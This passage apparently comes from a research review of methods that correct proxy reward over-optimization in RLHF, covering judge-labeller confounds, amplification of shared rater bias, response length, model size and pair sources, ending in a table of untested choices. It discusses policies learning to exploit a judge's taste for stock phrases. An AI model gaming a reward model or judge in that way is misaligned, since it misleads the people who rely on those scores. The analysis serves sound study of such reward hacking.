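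This experiment changed the labeller and the judge together, so the policy still trained towards the preferences of the model that later judged it. If that judge scores stock phrases too highly, for example, a more accurate proxy will teach the policy to use them. Having GPT-4.1 nano judge the policies trained on Skywork labels, and Skywork judge those trained on GPT-4.1 nano labels, would test for this. The saved outputs are enough to do so without further training.

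Similarly, Ono and colleagues regraded policies with GPT-4.1 nano and Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. This changed the win rates but not the order of the methods. Ackermann and colleagues did not regrade their 2025 policies with a second judge or have people judge them. They say they care more about gold reward than about actual human preferences in this setup.

Judging one response per prompt also can't show whether a policy has become repetitive. Qwen's chatbot answers had only 5% fewer distinct meanings than with PPO, and most of that drop came after the second retraining. Ackermann and colleagues give no figure for the starting policy, so it's unclear how much variety ordinary PPO had already removed.

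### Choices that no one has varied

The gold labels are perfectly consistent, whereas people disagree. Random disagreement would make the proxy harder to train, but it could also make the weights matter more, because it stops the training loss from approaching zero. One can test this without new judgements by dividing the stored gold scores by a constant, then drawing each label at random with its Bradley-Terry probability. The constant should be chosen so that the labels disagree about as often as people do.

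A bias that raters share would be more harmful. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces how such a shift passes from the labels through the reward model to the policy. If it changes the learned reward difference between two responses by Δr, the optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength β changes their relative odds by a factor of

exp(Δr / β).

With Δr = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the factor exp(Δr/β) is about 7. If the reference moves twice and all three proxies share the bias, the exponent triples and the factor rises to about 400, assuming every round converges. Importance weights can't remove the bias, because the label's probability cancels out of them. With human labels, the corrected method could therefore amplify a shared bias more than ordinary PPO does at the same β.

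**Longer responses.** The chatbot answers had at most 106 tokens, and neither a fixed exponent nor a geometric mean over tokens carries over well to long outputs. If a policy moves by half a nat per token, it moves by 20 nats over a 40-token summary and 500 over a 1,000-token answer. By the earlier log-normal calculation, an exponent of 0.03 would then leave 93% of the pairs effective for the summary but only 17% for the long answer. With the geometric mean that Ackermann and colleagues recommend, the weights would vary by 23% for the summary but only 4.5% for the long answer, so the correction would fade as responses grew.

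The 2025 study used policies of at most 6.9 billion parameters and proxies of at most 2.8 billion, so it remains untested whether larger proxies need less correction. Ono and colleagues found that their own method's advantage shrank as policy and proxy grew together, and they suggest that small proxies become inaccurate sooner. Varying the proxy's size while keeping the policy fixed would test this directly.

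**Pairs from several policies.** Ackermann and colleagues name the need for the source policy's probabilities as a limitation. If there are several known sources, one can still compute weights. Suppose that policy μⱼ wrote both responses in a share cⱼ of the pairs for every prompt. Then

w = π(y⁺|x) π(y⁻|x) / Σⱼ cⱼ μⱼ(y⁺|x) μⱼ(y⁻|x).

This takes one pass over the data for each source policy. If the sources are unknown, or are commercial models whose probabilities aren't available, one would have to estimate the ratio, for example with a classifier that tells old responses from new ones. A poor classifier would make the weights look misleadingly even, as it did in the advertising study. The remaining option is to weight by the current policy's probability alone, as Weighted Preference Optimization does. Ackermann and colleagues think this may be reasonable when the original policy is unavailable.

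The last column of this table estimates the error from expecting the published summarization gain of 7 to 11 points in a different setup.

| Choice | Evidence | Likely direction of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | One seed in most tables; gains of 8.5 to 10.0 points at m = 2 for Pythia 1B | Either way |
| Strength of the baseline | From 21.0% to 62.9% for Pythia 1B across studies | Too low for a collapsing baseline |
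| Number of pairs | Beats PPO from 25,000 pairs up, but loses to DPO-style methods when pairs are scarce | Too high for small datasets |
| Interval between retrainings | Best at 100,000 samples, the longest tested | Too high for shorter intervals |
| Labeller and judge | Gain of 13.4 points with GPT-4.1 nano in both roles | Probably too high for an independent judge |
| Output diversity | 5% fewer distinct meanings on one chatbot task | Slightly too high if variety matters |
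| Label noise | Not measured | Unclear |
| Response length | Not measured above 106 tokens | Probably too high for long responses |
| Model size | No policy above 6.9 billion parameters, no proxy above 2.8 billion | Probably too high for large proxies |
| Source of the pairs | Not measured for mixed or unknown sources | Too high if the weights are poor estimates |
| Human evaluation | None | Probably too high |
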